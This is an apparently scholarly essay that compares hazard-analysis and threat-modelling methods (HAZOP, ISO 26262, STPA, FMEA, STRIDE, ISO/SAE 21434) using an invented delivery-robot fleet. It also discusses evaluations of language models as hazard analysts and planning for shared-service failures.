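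Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a guide-word method adapted to software and robots. Their machine, MammoBot, has two arms that hold up patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The guide words were omission, commission (acting without a valid reason), early, late and value (a wrong quantity, such as too much force). Using these and an analysis of unsafe commands, the team found that many hazards arose without any component failing, through poor timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing. They turned the findings into new requirements while MammoBot was still a prototype.

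A HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design. It is less likely to notice that the intention itself is wrong.

### Rating malfunctions in the car industry

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard that requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment at the concept stage. Engineers combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur, then rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injury, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injury. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm. C3 means they mostly could not.

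The three ratings determine how strict the development process must be. The lowest result, QM (quality management), means that ordinary good practice is enough. Above it are four safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the results in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings when each is at least 1: a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM.

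The standard covers road vehicles, but the developer of a pavement robot could use the same method. Suppose a motor fault could drive a robot off the kerb in front of a cyclist. If the injuries would be severe (S2), the cycle routes are busy (E4) and the cyclist would have no time to swerve (C3), the sum is 9 and the level is C. If the developer keeps the robots away from busy cycle routes and exposure falls to E2, the sum is 7 and the level is A.

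Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) show how much such limits matter in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. They analysed driverless delivery vans that a central computer guides around a depot. The need for an emergency stop rated only QM at low speed with people kept out of the vans' area, but C at higher speed with people walking freely. Their advice to start with slow vans in a closed area is sensible, but the lower ratings hold only while somebody enforces the speed limit and keeps people out.

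The analysis also has two weaknesses that do not show in the ratings. All eight of its hazards begin with a fault or a loss of function, so it does not cover a worker who steps out from behind a parked van while everything is working. It also allows a van to drive for up to three seconds without contact with the central computer, based on a calculation that a van at 15 mph would travel 10 m in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. At that speed it would travel about 20 m.

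The number of combinations can also become unmanageable. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier project in which engineers followed ISO 26262 closely and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for one limited use of a driverless vehicle. Many were duplicates, because different malfunctions can produce the same movement. For example, a car may drift into the oncoming lane because of poor lane detection, a bad position estimate or a steering fault.

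Graubohm and colleagues therefore start from what someone outside the car could observe. They list six main deviations, which are missing or improper acceleration, braking and changes of direction. If the fleet's robots had 60 possible malfunctions and 50 situations, combining them would give 3,000 scenarios, whereas using the six deviations would give 300. The list of deviations also covers wrong movements that no malfunction caused. An analyst of Uber's test car could have written down "fails to brake for a pedestrian away from a crossing" without foreseeing that the software would keep changing how it classified the pedestrian. Analysts still need to examine the causes separately afterwards.

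### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Graubohm and colleagues point out that an analyst who looks only for malfunctions will miss hazards from performance limits and foreseeable misuse. The car industry covers these hazards in a companion standard, ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and in full in 2022. The standard deals with the safety of the intended functionality, and it divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The table applies this division to the example fleet.

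| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A robot crosses at traffic lights on a dry, overcast day | Low sun blinds a robot's cameras at a crossing |
| Unknown | A robot copes with a carnival procession that nobody planned for | A person with a walking frame steps in front of a robot, and nobody suspects that its cameras are slow to detect such people |

The developer tries to shrink both unsafe groups. It can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or restricting the operating conditions, and then testing the result. It first has to find unknown unsafe scenarios, through analysis, testing and driving in varied conditions. Some will always remain undiscovered, so before release the developer has to estimate the risk from them and argue that it is acceptably low.

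The division is useful because it discourages developers from assuming their list of hazards is complete. But "known" means known to the developer, so a hazard that other companies understand well may count as unknown. Scenarios can also move between groups without anyone noticing. By Waymo's account, this happened with stopped school buses after its August 2025 software release. After each update, developers therefore need to review the safe scenarios too.

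### One command: "start crossing the road"

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not a component fails. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out why they might occur.

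In the example fleet, the robot's computer normally decides when to start crossing a road. If it cannot decide, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who can send the command to cross. STPA covers four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No command when the robot should move | A robot on a traffic island keeps waiting after the lights change, and pedestrians step into the road to get past | The robot blocks the way |
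| A command that itself creates a hazard | The robot starts while a car is close enough to reach it | The robot is in a vehicle's path |
| A command that comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts at the end of the green phase and is still on the road when the cars move off | The robot is in a vehicle's path |
| A command that ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot gives up halfway because the data link drops | The robot is in a vehicle's path and blocks the crossing |

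The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. Even if nothing has failed, there are at least two reasons the robot might start while a car is close enough to reach it.

One involves only the robot. At 6 km/h, it takes 4.8 seconds to cross an 8 m road, and a car at 50 km/h covers 67 m in that time. The cameras reliably detect cars up to 60 m away, as their supplier promised. The computer may therefore not detect a car 65 m away and, following its rules correctly, start a crossing that the robot doesn't have time to finish.

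The other involves the remote assistant. On a wet evening many robots request help, and the video reaches the assistant two seconds late. The assistant takes 1.5 seconds to decide, and the command takes another half second to reach the robot. Each delay is within its specification, but the robot starts to cross four seconds after the moment shown in the video. Crossing takes another 4.8 seconds. In those 8.8 seconds an approaching car can travel 122 m, about twice the distance the cameras can cover.

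Both scenarios lead to the same design requirement. The robot must not start across a road until it has confirmed for itself that no vehicle can reach the crossing before the robot is clear of it. The images it relies on must be no more than half a second old when it starts moving. The assistant's command then only gives permission to cross, and the robot makes the final check.

On a 50 km/h road, the robot would need to detect cars 74 m away, even without a safety margin, and its cameras cannot do this. The developer could buy sensors with a longer range, restrict crossings to traffic lights, or keep the robots on streets with a 30 km/h limit. In the relevant 5.3 seconds, a car at 30 km/h covers 44 m, and one breaking the limit at 40 km/h covers 59 m, just within the cameras' range. Choosing among these options is easy during design but becomes expensive after 200 robots have been built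 with the wrong cameras.

An FMEA of the same command would cover the cameras, computer, radio, motors and brakes. If a camera or the radio fails at the kerb, the robot waits, and the analyst would probably record this as safe. If a motor fails halfway across, the robot stops in the road, a hazard that an FMEA should reveal quickly. But the FMEA would miss both scenarios above, because in each the cameras, the link and the assistant all perform as specified. An alert engineer might add "video arrives late" as a failure mode, but the method doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether 60 m is far enough. A HAZOP team would probably notice the late video through the guide word "late". It could still miss the problem with the cameras' range, since the robot is behaving as its designers intended.

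STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, and analysts need training to use it well. The results also depend on what the diagram includes. If shop staff sometimes push a waiting robot off the kerb to clear their doorway, the analysis will miss this unless the diagram shows them as people who can move the robot.

### How the methods perform in trials

A good test of a hazard analysis is whether it identifies a real accident that the analysts don't know about. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by electricity companies, ran such a test on a real nuclear plant design. Its analysts applied several methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, without knowing that an accident had already occurred at a plant of that design. According to Teikari, only STPA produced a scenario that matched the accident.

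The analysts did not know about the accident, so hindsight could not have guided them. But Teikari took the result from an introduction to STPA by Leveson and her colleagues, who have an interest in the method's success, and one accident is a small sample. EPRI itself was more cautious and, according to Williams and Clark, found no single method adequate for the hazards of digital systems.

EPRI's research led to a method that combines STPA with fault trees. Williams and Clark tried it on a hypothetical but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of events that would disable the system, and adding unsafe commands raised the total to 256. Of the 220 new combinations, 100 involved no hardware failure. This shows how much a hardware analysis can leave out, but adding events to a fault tree automatically multiplies the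 combinations, and nobody checked how many of the new ones could happen in a real plant.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of exercises with staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 59 participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems. Without their knowledge, each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results.

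These results are weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The organisers had chosen systems on which other methods had already failed, so STPA could only do better, and no group tried a new FMEA or HAZOP on the same systems. The groups could also ask an expert about STPA, and the lead author, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The exercises do show that people new to STPA can learn it quickly and use it to find serious flaws.

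In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours per task to write safety requirements for the software.

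| Method | Mean share of all requirements listed | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 |

The groups using STPA wrote the most requirements and took the longest. STPA produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA, but the groups using it took close to the two-hour limit on average, so some may have stopped before finishing.

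The shares in the second column add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if the groups had found some of the same requirements and the total had counted each only once. It is unlikely that the groups had no requirements in common, so the total probably includes repeats. The column therefore seems to show how many requirements each group listed, rather than what share of the distinct requirements it found. The range of requirement types is a better measure, and by that measure STPA's lead over FMEA is small. The experiment also produced only nine group reports, all from students with little experience of safety analysis.

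STPA offered less at Loviisa, where Koivisto used it to analyse the backup cooling for a pool of spent nuclear fuel and compared his results with the plant's existing risk model. He found all 40 failure modes that an earlier FMEA had listed for 27 components, and described human errors in more detail than the model did, but he concluded that STPA offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". He does not mention any precaution to stop the old list from influencing the new one, so the complete match is weak evidence that STPA is thorough. The system was also simple, and people operated it by hand.

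An earlier study of a Canadian reactor's shutdown system had a similar outcome. Teikari reports that STPA revealed more hazards and causes than FMEA had, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

STPA seems most worthwhile where software and people share control, as they do in the example fleet, and least worthwhile for simple equipment. The developer should still use FMEA for the fleet's motors and brakes, where it is quicker.

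None of these studies measured whether an analysis predicted later accidents. EPRI and the nuclear regulator used events that had already occurred, and the other comparisons used lists that analysts had written. A direct test is difficult because a successful analysis leads to a design change that prevents the accident. The fleet's developer could still learn something by keeping an unaltered copy of its pre-launch analysis and comparing it with the first year's near misses. If the analysis covered 30 of 40 near misses, the developer could look for what the other ten had in common.

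### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis involves a lot of writing, so engineers have begun to use language models for parts of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that uses these models for several STPA tasks. The researchers tested it on analyses by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy.

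A larger test gave much worse results. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from carmakers' hazard analyses, all concerning a vehicle that drives forward when it should not. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Given a description of the situation and three worked examples, each model had to describe the hazard, name the people at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability.

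The models were very good at naming the people at risk but poor at describing how the hazard would develop in the particular situation, where the best score was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the engineers had described a car on a downhill road hitting another 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. But Wu and colleagues' published summary of this case does not mention a slope either, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it was not given.

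The ratings were also unreliable. The best score for the safety integrity level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for comparison scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Controllability ratings were a particular problem. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 m ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated controllability C1 because the driver had time to react, which made the safety integrity level B. The model's rating of C3 raised it to D.

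Overrating a hazard would waste effort, but underrating one is more dangerous. Of the cases that engineers placed at levels A to C, the models wrongly rated 14.9% as QM, which would remove the special safety requirements. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. A reviewer should therefore not take a long written justification as a sign that the rating is right.

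Newer models may do better, and a single type of malfunction cannot represent the whole field. Both studies also measure agreement with human analysts, so finding a real hazard the engineers had missed would not raise a model's score and might lower it. For now, a developer could reasonably use a model to suggest further scenarios, which people can check and discard, but should leave the ratings to engineers.

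### Analyses that come too late or grow too long

Even a good analysis achieves little if it comes after the design is fixed. FMEA and fault trees work best on a finished design, as Teikari notes, which gives engineers a reason to wait. But by the time the design is finished, the fleet's developer may have signed the contract for its cameras, and there will be pressure to describe 60 m as sufficient. Thomas and colleagues repeat the STPA handbook's advice to involve engineers, designers and regulators before most of the critical decisions are final. An assessor can check whether the analysis came early enough by asking for one part of the design that changed because of it. If nobody can name one, the analysis probably came too late or had no influence.

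An analysis can also produce more scenarios than anyone will read. Koivisto found that STPA gave a large number of them even for his simple cooling system, with no built-in way to rank them. He mentions a proposal to add risk priority numbers from FMEA, which he calls a crude solution. These numbers multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, so they can rank a minor hazard above a fatal one. For example, on scales from 1 to 10, a fatal collision that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a damaged parcel that scores 4, 4 and 3 gets 48. For a new machine, the likelihood score is also little more than a guess.

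The fleet's developer could instead sort its scenarios by the worst loss they could cause, and then by how soon a decision will become hard to reverse. The crossing scenarios would come near the top because they could kill someone and the camera order is due. The number of scenarios matters much less because, as Koivisto observes, it depends heavily on how far the analyst merges similar causes, so a list of 400 may be no more thorough than a list of 80.

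## Analysing attacks together with hazards

The hazard analysis of the command to cross the road assumed that the remote assistant sending it meant well, even if they saw the video late. An attacker who had taken over the assistant's account could send the same command on purpose as a lorry approached, and studying video delays would not show how easily that could happen. The methods for analysing attacks developed separately from hazard analysis, and a different department often uses them.

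### From assets to a risk value

Carmakers use a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment, which is set out in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. A United Nations regulation also requires a security risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. Neither the standard nor the regulation covers pavement robots, but the fleet's developer could follow the same steps.

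The analysts begin with assets, the things worth protecting, and decide whether each needs confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the fleet, the main asset is the authority to command the robots, which the cloud control service holds. A damage scenario describes the harm that would result if an asset lost one of these properties. The analysts rate its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They base the rating only on the consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the attack is.

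A threat scenario states how the property could be lost, and an attack path is the series of steps that would lead to that loss. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts can work down from a threat scenario or up from known weaknesses. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low, and usually give the threat the rating of its most feasible path. They then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The developer avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it (through insurance, for example) or accepts it.

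The table follows two attacks on the example fleet through these steps. The scenarios are invented, but the ratings follow the standard's own examples.

| Step | Cloud control service | One robot |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Authority to command the fleet | Software in the robot |
| Damage scenario | Many robots drive into traffic and people die | One robot drives into traffic and someone dies |
| Impact | Severe | Severe |
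| Threat scenario | An outsider sends commands as an administrator | An outsider changes the robot's software |
| Attack path | Obtain an administrator's login and use it over the internet | Take a robot, open it, connect to its maintenance port and put it back on the street |
| Feasibility, by type of access | High | Very low |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 |

The developer would deal with the cloud account first, which is right because a single login reaches all 200 robots. But the account gets the higher value only because an attacker can reach it from anywhere. The ratings don't reflect the number of robots, because both impacts are already at the top of the scale, where one death and a dozen score the same.

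To reduce this risk, the developer could remove any command that moves all the robots at once and require a second administrator to approve unusual ones. The hazard analysis has already produced another defence, which is for each robot to make its own final check before crossing, so that a false command will not send it in front of a lorry. An intruder who could also install software could delete that check, so software updates should require a different account from the one used to send commands.

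### When physical access seems to settle the matter

Suppose now that the robots' shared maintenance password also works over the mobile data link, so that a thief who extracts it from one robot can command the whole fleet. The consequence is the same as with the administrator's account, but the attack begins with physical access, so its feasibility is still very low and its risk value is still 2.

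*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines this problem in the standard, which gives three example methods for rating feasibility. One is based only on the type of access and rates every physical attack as very low. Another uses a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou show that no physical attack can score above 0.91 with this formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give an open maintenance port and a carefully protected chip the same rating.

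The third method adds up points for the effort an attacker would need.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Skill | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
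| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Feasibility is high for a total of up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. An attack in which a proficient thief uses standard equipment to read a password from an open port within a day scores 3 points, because stealing the robot gives unlimited access. Its feasibility is high and its risk value is 5. The attack in the table, in which the thief has to return the robot unnoticed, scores 13, which is still high feasibility. The choice of method therefore moves both attacks from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

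Breier and Hou propose asking what the attacker gains beyond the one unit. If the result works on other units, or defeats a check that other protections depend on, the developer needs stronger evidence that the part can resist attack. If each robot had its own password, a thief would gain only the stolen robot. This change costs little before production and removes the most serious consequence of the theft.

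### How a lack of attacks becomes a low rating

The points method has its own weakness, which matters most for new products. The time and skill an attack requires depend on what attackers already know. Breier and Hou give the example of an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a chip while it checks whether its software is genuine. The first person to try this on a type of chip may need up to six months, and the attack scores 27 points, or very low feasibility. Once someone publishes the method, a follower with the same equipment needs about a week to attack the same type of chip, and the score falls to 11, or high feasibility. The follower's rating can also be medium or low, depending on how easily they can get at the vehicle, so one attack can receive all four ratings.

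Nobody has published an attack on the example fleet's robots, so its analysts have to imagine the first attacker. They guess that an attack would take months, which adds 17 points to the difficulty score, whereas one month would have added 4. If they also treat the developer's unpublished documents as an obstacle, they add up to 11 more. They have then treated the lack of published attacks as evidence that the robot is difficult to attack, although it may only mean that nobody has tried. The quiet period that Clark and colleagues describe after a software release would lead analysts to the same mistake.

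Breier and Hou would rate every attack as if someone had already published the method, and would assume a part has no resistance until there is evidence of it. For the most serious cases they want test results that the analysts can review, because a supplier's description of its protections doesn't show how strong they are. This seems right for a machine that may be on the street for ten years. But nearly every physical attack on a new robot will start with a high rating, which makes the ratings less useful for deciding what to do first. Analysts instead have to set those priorities by what an attacker would gain.

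Breier and Hou checked the approach against ten published attacks on car components between 2008 and 2025. The two methods based on access would have rated all ten as very low. If the impact was assumed to be major, Breier and Hou's own rules would have required test results for eight and documents for the other two. But they chose the ten attacks, all of which had succeeded, so the check could not show how often the rules would require tests of parts that were already secure.

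A new design also has no list of known flaws to start from. Shaked and Messe (2025), in *Automated Reasoning for Vulnerability Management by Design*, suggest starting from classes of weakness, which exist before anyone has found a particular flaw. In their example, an operating system has two known flaws that involve memory errors. The designer can patch both, or choose hardware that prevents this class of error, including flaws nobody has reported yet. Their software finds the parts of a design that still have untreated weaknesses. It counts a weakness as treated once the designer assigns the recommended protection, so a clean result is little evidence that the protection works.

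Ratings from the design stage also tend to ignore what the machine is doing when it is attacked. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, point out that an attack on satellite positioning matters much less when a car is parked than when it is on a motorway. The fleet's analysts should therefore rate each attack separately for a robot in the depot, on a pavement and on a level crossing. They should give the level crossing rating the most weight even if robots are rarely there, because an attacker can wait until one is crossing.

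Attackers can undermine safety ratings in the same way. Keeping the robots away from busy cycle routes lowered the required safety integrity level, but an intruder who controls a robot can drive it onto those routes. The lower level is justified only for accidental faults, unless the robot enforces the restriction itself and the intruder cannot change it.

### Joining the two analyses

PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018, deals with the effect of security on safety in connected vehicles. Its recommendations cover company policy and culture, development, the upkeep of defences, incidents, design, and the company's contribution to the security of others. The safety consultancy Adelard developed the code. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe how to use it and point out that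 security can change the boundaries of the system under analysis and make safety assumptions invalid. For the fleet, the joint analysis should include the company that hosts the cloud service, even though that company may barely appear in a safety analysis.

Their process has seven steps. The team describes the system, identifies possible attackers, and compares the safety requirements with the security policies. It then makes an initial joint analysis of hazards and vulnerabilities, works out specific attack scenarios, ranks them by their consequences and the ability an attacker would need, and reviews the defences. The team compares the requirements and policies early because conflicts are easier to resolve before anyone has designed around one side.

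A door is a simple example of such a conflict. It must unlock in a fire but keep thieves out, and a thief may set off the fire alarm to get in. If the safety and security teams write their requirements separately, whoever installs the lock will have to choose between them. If the teams work together, they may notice that people need to leave without a key but rarely need to enter without one, so the door can open freely from the inside only. Firefighters will still need to get in, so someone must decide who holds their key.

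The example fleet has similar conflicts. Passers-by need a button to stop a robot that is trapping someone, but a thief could use it too. The button could cut power to the wheels but leave the parcel lid locked. Login rules are harder to settle. Blocking an account after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but it also lets an attacker lock out all five assistants by typing wrong passwords, leaving robots waiting for help. The developer could restrict logins to the control room's own computers, block accounts there less quickly, and let a supervisor restore access.

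Bloomfield and colleagues adapt HAZOP by bringing in security specialists, adding security guide words and including malicious acts among the possible causes. STPA-Sec extends STPA in a similar way and still starts from losses and unsafe commands. *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (Bakirtzis, Sherburne and colleagues, 2020) argues that this approach suits machines better than guarding each component separately, because a fault and an attack can lead to the same unsafe command.

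In the crossing example, STPA identified short camera range and late video as non-malicious causes of an unsafe start. STPA-Sec adds malicious ones, such as a forged command or deliberately delayed video. Requiring the robot to check the road for itself, using images no more than half a second old, covers both attacks.

It also gives attackers a new target, since the robot has to know how old its images are. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks that delay the messages machines use to synchronise their clocks, without altering their content. If the robot's cameras and computer keep separate clocks, such an attack could make an old image look fresh. Encryption would not help, because every message is genuine. A designer who knew this might have the computer time each image using the computer's own clock.

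### What TIGARS found on an experimental vehicle

TIGARS was a British and Japanese project whose test vehicle was a Yamaha golf cart, converted to detect obstacles and control its own speed and intended as a taxi on private land. The team compared its development with PAS 11281 and did a joint HAZOP, concentrating on the parts that used machine learning. The team assumed that attackers would be skilled and know the vehicle well, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. This assumption avoids the low ratings that new products otherwise get.

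One entry in the analysis lists hardware failure and tampering with the lens as causes of losing the camera image, and an unnecessary emergency stop as the resulting hazard. The team recommended automatic checks that the camera is working and that the image is good enough, which would help with either cause. It noted that an attacker could trigger the stop at a chosen moment, for example in the middle of a junction. A safety engineer considering only accidental failures might have regarded the stop as the safe outcome. The team also found that false data sent to the part that sets the speed could make the cart crash into obstacles its laser sensors had detected.

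The cart also braked unnecessarily in the laboratory without any attacker, because a single wrong distance reading was enough to stop it completely. The engineers proposed that it should brake only after several braking signals in a row. This would also hinder an attacker who can insert one false reading, but it would delay a genuine stop. Uber's test car in Tempe had a one-second pause for much the same reason. A joint analysis has to determine how many signals it is acceptable to require at each speed.

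Bloomfield and colleagues found that the cart's development had dealt with security only "in a preliminary manner", and expected industry to find PAS 11281 challenging. They remark that autonomous technology may follow a cycle that "first focuses on functionality" and adds assurance and security step by step. This could explain many late discoveries, because developers fix the architecture in the prototype before anyone has asked how to defend it. They recommend that developers define this cycle openly, check at the start whether they can add assurance later, and analyse hazards and attacks at every stage. For the fleet, developers might check whether the prototype's radio can store a separate key for each robot.

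Their remark comes from experience with a research vehicle that was not being prepared for sale, and they acknowledge that a mature product might have done better. Adelard was also testing a method it had helped to write. The project shows that a joint analysis is practical and can produce useful changes, but not that it finds more than separate analyses of safety and security would, because the team did not have a second group carry those out for comparison.

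### How much threat modelling finds

Threat modelling is the general name for looking for ways a design could be attacked. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions that sum it up: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? There is evidence on the last question for STRIDE, a Microsoft method that analysts often use to find threat scenarios.

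STRIDE stands for six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Analysts draw how data moves through the system, and the type of each element determines which threats apply. Someone outside the system, such as a remote assistant, is open to spoofing and repudiation. A data link is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a running program is open to all six. For each combination of element and threat type, the analysts go through a list of typical threats, discard those that don't apply, and write up the rest.

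Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well STRIDE works. Over three years, 57 master's students in Belgium worked in teams to apply it to a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the third year the system already had login and access controls, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

| Measure (mean per team) | First two years, 10 teams | Third year, 4 teams |
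|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Person-hours spent | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision: share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Recall: share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour, before writing up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The teams were usually right about the threats they reported, but they found only 36% of those that applied. Most teams did worse than that. The median team found only about a quarter, while one team found 53 of 55 threats and another 38 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, although teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to do better.

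They overlooked denial of service more than any other type of attack. An attack that would stop a newspaper's website from loading could leave one of the fleet's robots stranded on a crossing.

The study measured recall only against the threats in Microsoft's own lists that two experts judged applicable, so nothing outside the lists could count as correct. It therefore shows how thoroughly beginners apply a list, but not whether the list contains the attacks that a new kind of robot will face. The study also had no group working without STRIDE. In the third year, the teams wrote better login requirements after using the method than before, but by then they had also spent many more hours on the system.

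Later studies compared versions of the method. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it to the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. Productivity did not differ, so the extra high-priority threats may have taken extra time. For a team with a fixed deadline and dangerous machines, considering risk first still seems the better choice. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka, 2022) repeated a comparison between analysing a system element by element and analysing its interactions, because earlier results had been inconclusive and gave practitioners little basis for choosing a technique.

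The fleet's developer could estimate how many threats its analysis has missed by having two teams study the cloud service independently. Suppose one team finds 30 threats and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the threats, there are 24 / 0.4 = 60 in total. Together the teams have found 42, so about 18 are missing. Both teams probably overlook the same obscure threats, so the true number missing is probably higher.

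### The case for separate analyses

There are good reasons to keep the analyses separate. Safety engineers know about braking distances and injuries, security engineers know how people break into systems, and few people are expert in both. Threats also change faster than hazards. A robot's stopping distance stays much the same for years, but a newly published attack can make a security rating obsolete overnight, and a safety team cannot repeat its whole analysis each time. A joint analysis may also neglect attacks that injure nobody. Hamad and Steinhorst complain that risk assessments already concentrate on safety and can miss other effects of an attack. For example, the fleet's cameras film thousands of pedestrians, and a list of collisions would not include the theft of that video.

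Bakirtzis and colleagues reply that having safety and security engineers work in isolation creates significant design risks, because a change that helps one may harm the other. They support this with reasoning and a model of an oil and gas pipeline, but do not compare teams that worked together with teams that did not. The jammer that could strand a robot on a railway poses the kind of risk they describe, because no single department could identify that risk.

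Threats change quickly, which is a better reason to review safety and security on separate schedules than to analyse them separately. A new attack can invalidate a safety claim that depends on a security assumption, even if the safety documents have not changed. Bloomfield and colleagues advise reviewing the hazard analysis periodically in operation, and also whenever a safety-related part changes or new information about threats appears. The security team can follow new attacks every week, as long as it knows which ones to report to the safety team.

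A sensible compromise is for both teams to work from the same list of losses and the same control diagram, keep their own detailed analyses, and maintain one short list of the security assumptions behind the safety claims. For the fleet, the list might include these:

- Only a remote assistant can send the command to cross.
- Only the developer can change the robot's software.
- The data link fails at random, and rarely at the same time for many robots.

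Each assumption needs a named security engineer who watches for evidence against it and a named safety engineer who decides what the robots must stop doing if the assumption proves false. Anyone with a jammer can already make the third assumption false, so the safety engineer would have to reconsider the level crossing before the first delivery.

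## Planning for the failure of shared services

A jammer, a power cut at the mobile masts or a fault at the network operator could each cut the data link to many of the example fleet's robots at once. Engineers call an event that disables several machines or protections together a common-cause failure. Developers easily overlook such failures because they test machines one at a time, but the robots in the fleet share electricity, mobile data, satellite positioning, maps, software and remote assistants.

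Suppose tests show that a robot is out of action 1% of the time (all figures for the fleet are invented). If the robots fail independently, about two of the 200 will be stopped at any moment, and people in the city will hardly notice. If half of the lost time comes from shared failures, the average is still 1%, but all 200 robots stop together for about 44 hours a year, assuming they run day and night. Testing one robot would not show which of these patterns the fleet has.

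Guidance for engineers has had the same gap. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that the University of York's body of knowledge on assuring autonomous systems did not treat resilience as a distinct topic. They advise developers to set resilience requirements for the whole service first, then divide them among vehicles and components. For the fleet, one requirement might be that, whatever fails, no more than five robots ever block a pavement or crossing for over two minutes.

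### Removing one service at a time

The developer can start from the control diagram it drew for the hazard analysis and list everything that more than one robot relies on, including things the developer does not own, such as traffic lights. It then imagines losing each service in turn and writes down the state a robot would settle into, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Finally, it asks whether that state is still safe when all the robots enter it within a few minutes of each other.

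| Shared service lost | What one robot does | What happens when all 200 do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | Finishes crossing and parks at the kerb | Robots fill narrow pavements, and no assistant can move them |
| Satellite positioning | Slows down, then stops if it cannot work out where it is | Robots stop in doorways and at dropped kerbs across the city |
| Traffic lights | Waits at the crossing and asks for help | Requests overwhelm the assistants, and robots collect at crossings |
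| Correct maps | Follows the detour on its map | Every robot takes the same alley |
| Working software | Stops after a faulty update | No robots with the older version are left to replace them |
| Remote assistants | Waits for an answer | Every robot that needs help stays where it is |

The safe state may be badly chosen even for one vehicle. The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, because a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic is not safe.

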